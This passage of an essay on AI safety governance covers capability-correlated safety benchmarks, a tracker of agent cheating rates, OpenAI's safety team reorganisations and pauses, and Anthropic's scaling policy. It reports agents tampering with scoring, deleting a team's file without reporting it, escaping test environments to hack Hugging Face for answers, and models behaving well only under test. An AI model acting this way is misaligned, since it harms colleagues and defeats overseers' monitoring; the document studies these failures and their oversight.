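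Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that this kind of pressure gradually changes what people consider safe. Their title refers to a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan identified in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each flight that returned made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove that it was safe.

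Barkett and colleagues think that safety staff at AI labs now face the same reversed burden of proof, and that a lab could follow all its safety procedures and still drift into disaster. They chose *Challenger* and two other cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases don't show how often such pressure ends in failure. Their claims about the labs rest mainly on the analogy and on public complaints by researchers who left. But they identify a real weakness in relying on a clean record, since luck may be the only reason a model hasn't caused a disaster so far.

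Delaney and colleagues point out that a company also has an incentive to design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write them helps only partly, because the outsiders may want to be hired again. A company can do well without cheating if the usual benchmarks reward it for things it was going to do anyway.

### How much of a safety score is capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common such benchmarks are. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off an improvement in general capability as progress on safety.

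They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put all the tests on one scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the twelve results that spreads the models out most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

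Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the results, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Next they checked whether each safety benchmark puts the models in the same order as the capability score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models it is:

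correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The table below applies this to five models. The capability scores come from Ren and colleagues, but the safety scores are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness (invented) | Refusing misuse (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 70 | 40 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 74 | 65 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 55 | 70 |
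| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 48 | 85 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 30 | 55 |

On truthfulness, only the top two models swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On refusing misuse, Mixtral drops from first to last and Llama-2 rises from fourth to first. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 9 and 1, which add up to 28, so the correlation is 1 − 168/120, or −0.4.

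In this example, Meta could announce that Llama-3's truthfulness score had risen from 55 to 74, even if it had only built a bigger model. It could not raise the score for refusing misuse in the same way, because the bigger model scores slightly lower.

The measured correlations varied widely. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model, and they regarded any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

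| What the benchmark measures | Benchmarks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering questions used in oversight experiments | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | AdvGLUE++, AdvGLUE, ANLI | 0.46 to 0.82 |
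| Avoiding social bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

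About half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. They mostly test whether a model knows the right answers to questions about subjects such as ethics, biology and common misconceptions. Several of the others test how a model tends to behave, and more capable models often did worse on these. They flattered users more and knew more that could help an attacker. A lab that only makes its models more capable can therefore expect better scores for truthfulness and worse ones for sycophancy.

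The result for human preferences raises a problem for RLHF, which uses them to train models. People prefer clever assistants, so measures of preference partly measure cleverness. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, correlates highly with capability. This is a problem when people compare different models' scores and call the difference progress on oversight, but not when researchers keep the same models throughout an experiment and test whether debate helps a weaker judge find the right answers. Ren and colleagues reply that rules about proper use rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. For instance, one bias test includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions. Google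 DeepMind has reported results on these easier questions as a safety measure, although their correlation with capability is 0.77.

A better-designed measure can avoid the problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 90 per cent of the time and always says it is 90 per cent sure, while model B is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. Lower is better, so A gets the better score because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure based only on the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which gives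 both A and B a perfect result.

### Correlation across models that companies happened to build

Capability and truthfulness could rise together in these figures even if neither caused the other. The most capable models tend to be the newest, from companies that can afford both more chips and more safety staff. Those companies may also have worked harder on truthfulness.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The correlation was 0.70 for TruthfulQA, compared with 0.81 for chat models, and 0.64 for MT-Bench, compared with 0.79. Safety work in the later training may explain some of this pattern, but not most of it. But Tice and colleagues show that the choice of training text can make even a base model behave better, so differences in earlier safety work remain a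 possible explanation.

A strong correlation also doesn't mean that safety can improve only through capability. Tice and colleagues cut the rate of misaligned choices by four-fifths while capability fell slightly. If most companies had done the same to varying degrees, the correlations might have been quite different. Ren and colleagues accept that targeted methods can work, and cite some that made models more robust without improving their general capabilities.

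They go too far in concluding that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research. A poor test of truthfulness shows that researchers have measured truthfulness badly, which is only weak evidence that they were wrong to worry about it. Their advice to report each proposed safety benchmark's correlation with capability is sounder. A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should probably spend their time on something else.

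### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Newer tests focus on what AI agents do when they work on their own. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of these tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or does something it has no permission to do. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

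OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven of 20 places. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It lists Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent, at the bottom.

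The order of the top models may not mean much. Each model's rate is its average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, though not the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking.

Such a wide spread shows that training agents by reinforcement learning doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating, since some companies have nearly eliminated it on these tasks. It is less clear whether they did so through safety work. A weak agent may cheat because it can't do the job honestly, in which case a more capable one will cheat less without any special effort. But a capable agent can also find more loopholes, and Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy got worse with capability. Applying their method to the 20 models would show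 how closely the order follows a capability score. Even then, the newest models of the two leading companies have probably had both more computing power and more training against cheating, so it would still be hard to tell whether capability or safety work explained the results.

Gray Swan's figures for misuse are easier to interpret. An attempted jailbreak has a 1.4 per cent chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance from Gemini 4 Neon. More capable models know more about such weapons, and in 2024 they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so low rates probably reflect deliberate work on safeguards.

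Companies have commercial reasons to want both achievements. Customers don't want to buy an agent that deletes a colleague's files, and a company whose chatbot helped someone make a chemical weapon would face disastrous publicity. OpenAI had a particular reason to deal with cheating. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

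The improvement still matters. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learn to cheat in training later misbehave in more serious ways. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a similar warning about the tracker's results. If cheating does spread this way, the companies have a commercial reason to fix a fault that also matters for long-term risks. But low scores for cheating don't show that the companies would accept a large tax to fix a fault that customers never see.

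Good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another, either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models are older than those at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, and hacking tests may invite rule-breaking. But AISI regards its figures as minimums because its monitor misses some cases, and it warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

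Delaney and colleagues also note that an advanced model might behave well during a test and badly after release. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train on them, but a model might still recognise that a task is artificial.

Labs can compare versions of a model, but outsiders see only the finished one. A lab could show how much its safety work achieves by publishing a model's cheating rate and capability scores from before and after the training meant to stop the cheating.

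## OpenAI's safety teams, from separate units to part of research

A safety test can hold back a release only if someone at the company has the authority to act on the result. Since 2023 OpenAI has set up four teams to deal with the dangers or consequences of very advanced AI. It has dissolved three of them and disputes a report that it dissolved the fourth. Most of the four teams' work now happens inside OpenAI's research organisation.

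### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Gizmodo described the team's ultimate goal as controlling hypothetical superintelligent systems and preventing them from turning against people. The company gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, and they planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In December 2023 the team published experiments on training a strong model with a weaker model's judgments. Leike and others later gave the same problem to automated researchers at Anthropic.

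OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. The promise was less generous than it sounds, because the amount was fixed while the company was growing. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and then doubled its supply every year, the promised 20,000 chips would have been 10 per cent of the total after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so it could provide very little at first and still claim to be on schedule.

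The team seems to have received far less computing power than it expected. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its share never came close to 20 per cent. Leike wrote that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". These accounts come from one side, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures to settle the matter. But the team lasted only ten months, so it can't have used four years' worth of computing power. If OpenAI used the rest for safety work, it did so elsewhere in the company.

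In November 2023, before the team ended, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Sutskever apologised and signed it too, and Altman was back within days. Three directors whom Fortune (2024) describes as focused on safety lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out when nearly the whole staff wanted him back.

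Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left shortly before, told Fortune that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He could not speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

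### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He said that no lab, including OpenAI, was ready, and that he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely. OpenAI moved the team's other members to other teams.

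A month earlier, OpenAI had created Mission Alignment, a small team under Joshua Achiam that explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. Neither team had a promise of resources like Superalignment's or decided whether a model was safe to release, so losing them probably had little direct effect on releases.

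The Preparedness team was closer to those decisions. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to measure whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks or the spread of biological weapons, and to design safeguards. OpenAI used the team's tests to apply its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 and became an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams.

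OpenAI said at the time that it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. Under the framework, this group makes recommendations, management decides, and a board committee can overrule management. So even when Preparedness was clearly a separate team, it could not block a release on its own.

### One executive for research and safety

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. Stan (2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader, in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

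Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's reply a day later, in which a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

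The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Specialists in existing teams took over the separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether people who no longer work as one unit are still a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overall view. Jain could still put that view together, but under the July arrangement Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

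### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

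OpenAI says the three committed a "significant breach of trust". A spokesperson said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how they handled research information, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader praised the three and denied that the company had retaliated against them for raising concerns. OpenAI would not say which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

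The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor, and denied any contact with outsiders that their jobs did not call for. Each also gave a more specific account:

- Korbak said that the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
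- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.
- Balesni was working across companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him.

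No outside body is known to have examined either account. A company that investigates dangerous models has good reasons to control who sees the details, and it may be unable to discuss former employees' conduct in public. But the researchers' warning about a chilling effect could be right even if OpenAI had good grounds. Their former colleagues know that talking to an auditor came up in one dismissal, but not what would have been acceptable, so the cautious choice is to say less to auditors.

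The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company. OpenAI agreed with this request and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

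### The case for each arrangement

During training, a company's engineers make many of the choices that determine how a model behaves, such as what to reward, which tools an agent can use, what to log and when to stop a run. A separate team that receives the model a few weeks before launch can find faults, but fixing them may mean repeating months of work. Safety researchers who work alongside the engineers can object as soon as someone proposes a bad reward.

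The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do. It had not applied them to that evaluation because it underestimated the model, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese business report. Researchers took about a week to discover what had happened. So the safety research had succeeded, but nobody had made it a routine part of testing. Superalignment's experience also supports the argument, since being separate did not protect its supply of chips.

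However, an executive responsible for both research and safety has to decide between them, and a launch date is usually more definite than a risk. Safety staff whose managers also want the model to succeed may soften a warning before it reaches anyone who could act on it. The reversed burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe would make such a warning even easier to dismiss.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports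 that he also thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that he wanted labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, moving the safety teams back out of research would not be enough. OpenAI also did not lose a powerful independent team. Superalignment was separate, but it depended on the company's leaders for chips and had no say over releases. Preparedness tested models, but others decided what to do about the results. A company can place its safety researchers among its engineers and still give someone outside research the power to refuse a release. This arrangement is worrying when nobody outside research has that power.

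An organisation chart can't show whether alignment research has changed how OpenAI develops AI or been absorbed into that work. Better evidence would be a list of the people who can delay a release, records of delays and who demanded them, and changes to training that were made for safety despite drawbacks for the company. The most informative case would be a disagreement between a safety team and a product team about a model that was ready to sell.

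### Who can delay a release

Formally, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power. OpenAI created it in May 2024, just after the Superalignment resignations, and VentureBeat noted that it included many of the company's directors. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI confirmed the committee's authority in its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Paul Christiano, who joined in 2026, has the expertise to question what staff tell him.

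This is a real veto, and it lies outside the research organisation. But directors don't run tests themselves, so they depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong. That is one reason the October dismissals matter. According to the letter, Balesni had coordinated his work with board members as well as executives. If staff now hesitate to do that, the committee will have fewer occasions to use its veto, even though it keeps the formal power.

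### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August 2026, about a month after the reorganisation, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

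For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to deploy. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, another Chinese business report, that some of the work had resumed by 18 August but the largest planned run was still on hold. The company also moved many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring, as Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Glaese said things were still far from normal.

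OpenAI paused a second time in September, after another agent got out of its test environment. It suspended training and evaluation of its latest models, and any internal use that involved tools. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape and reached human reviewers 3 minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run. It planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task, because the model had tried to escape even though the old run already penalised escapes.

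These events changed the pace of development, which nothing in the history of RLHF did. They also show that a company can still stop training after merging safety with research. One of the two reasons for the August pause was a test result, so the framework had some effect before that danger had caused any harm.

It is harder to tell how much the pauses set OpenAI back. Altman said in August that he still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra had launched by 11 September. By then OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Some commentators suspected that the pauses were marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders can't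 easily rule out either. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to slow down. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion.

The three people who publicly explained the August pause, Altman, Glaese and Pachocki, were all executives. That fits the view that safety staff inside research can influence the largest decisions, but it doesn't show that safety staff could have stopped a run if those three had disagreed. The pauses also don't show what OpenAI would do without outside pressure, since its agents had just broken into another company's servers. In September, Altman also talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival labs, which suggests he saw competition as a limit on how long OpenAI could wait alone.

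### Changes to training, and the revised Model Spec

OpenAI's new monitoring is the clearest example of a safety measure that costs the company something at every stage of development. Other AI systems read a model's reasoning and check its actions for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol use tools, and it aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates the cost at about 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. If they occupy 1,000 chips, the monitors need about 200 more. (The figure has nothing to do with the 20 per cent promised to Superalignment, which was a share of the company's whole supply and was meant for research.)

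OpenAI accepted this substantial alignment tax in the part of the company that makes models more capable. Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI would revise with help from outside organisations. Whether OpenAI keeps the monitoring during the next chip shortage will be better evidence than its decision to introduce it, because almost nobody inside the company could have argued against introducing it in August.

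OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Safety* news page dates the revision to 29 October 2026. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, which comes first, means that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should normally treat people's instructions as the best guide to what they value. OpenAI removed much of the detailed advice about style, arguing that more capable models need judgment for situations the instructions don't cover.

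This is closer to what alignment researchers originally wanted than training a model to please about 40 contractors. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles, which could change training. But customers who give an agent a long task also want it to understand what they meant and use good judgment, so the revision suits the product as well as the research. It sets limits on what the models may do but does not specify who at OpenAI may stop a model's release.

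## Anthropic's release thresholds and the laws that now surround them

In September 2023, a month before OpenAI set up its Preparedness team, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for holding back its own models. A scaling policy sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it needs before going further.

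Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic treats that model as having reached this threshold.

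A policy like this lets people who disagree about the risks agree on a plan. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help build weapons loses little by promising safeguards that apply only if it can. The policy also gives everyone in the company a reason to care about safety work, because the company has to delay a model's release if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

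### From a promise to stop to a promise to explain

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | To keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a written case that a model is far from each threshold; tests every six months instead of three; adds a threshold for AI research | Good tests change too fast to fix in advance, and the old timetable led to rushed work |
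| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests by the time it reaches the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
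| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; separates the company's plans from its advice to the industry; adds risk reports and public safety goals | If a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI research twice; gives the company's trust a say over outside reviewers; shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive for a growing company |

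Version 3.0 made the biggest change. In version 2.2, Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.4, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to transform AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

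Neither commitment covers the case that worries people most, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic can still go ahead mainly because others are taking the same risks, as long as it publishes its reasoning and gets approval from its board and its trust.

The policy's treatment of competitors has changed accordingly. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but the promise itself had no such condition, and many readers understood it as a promise to stop alone if necessary. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026),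 a Russian summary of the company's announcement, adds that the thresholds had proved blurrier than expected and that one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements by itself.

These reasons are serious, because if Anthropic stopped for a year and two less careful labs carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence. But Richard Ngo criticised this argument in the dispute over RLHF, and it has the same weakness when every rival makes it about the others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, though GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

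Anthropic has also tended to adjust requirements around the time they start to matter. It narrowed the third level's security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that level into force. The threshold for AI research is harder to judge. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

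In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, not with the pace expected without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be met because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the threshold applies.

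### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 came with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

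Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a version with restrictions, while the selected organisations did not have to wait. Development doesn't seem to have slowed much, since Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, by June.

The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws. If other labs were going to reach the same level within months, it made sense to give defenders a head start.

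However, the scaling policy didn't require any of this. Two of its four thresholds concern different levels of chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern misaligned AI in positions of trust and automated research. None concerns hacking, and the policy's changelog lists no hacking threshold removed since February. On 2 April, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause in cases the policy didn't cover. The restricted release is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a product, but only weak evidence that the written thresholds made them do it.

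Commercial reasons could also explain the decision. A model that is too dangerous to sell gets a lot of publicity, and limited access makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone, since it later blamed a quarterly loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The organisations that tried the model early were also potential customers. None of this shows that the safety reason was insincere, but these benefits offset some of what Anthropic lost by waiting two months.

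The blogger Vonk (2026) mentions in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the US government had Fable 5 pulled in June. If so, the government caused that interruption, not the policy. By September, Vonk was using the model's successor, Fable 5.1.

### METR's reviews

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with a duty to explain, so the policy now depends heavily on how good the explanations are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic argues that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably lack the ability to do serious harm in secret, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and its safeguards would probably limit the damage if they were.

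In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, the evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

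The reason for their agreement matters because models' abilities grow with every generation. A company can truthfully say that its model is too weak to do much harm, but it may need a new argument for the next one. Under the scaling policy, a simple case based on limited abilities is enough while a threat is barely plausible. As the threat becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's controls. METR's review implies that this further evidence was not yet good enough.

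Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and asked only for small changes. It deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear, though its veto gave the reviewers a reason to be tactful.

A second review followed on 5 November, on better terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR could tell readers if the company had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

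### The delay of November 2026

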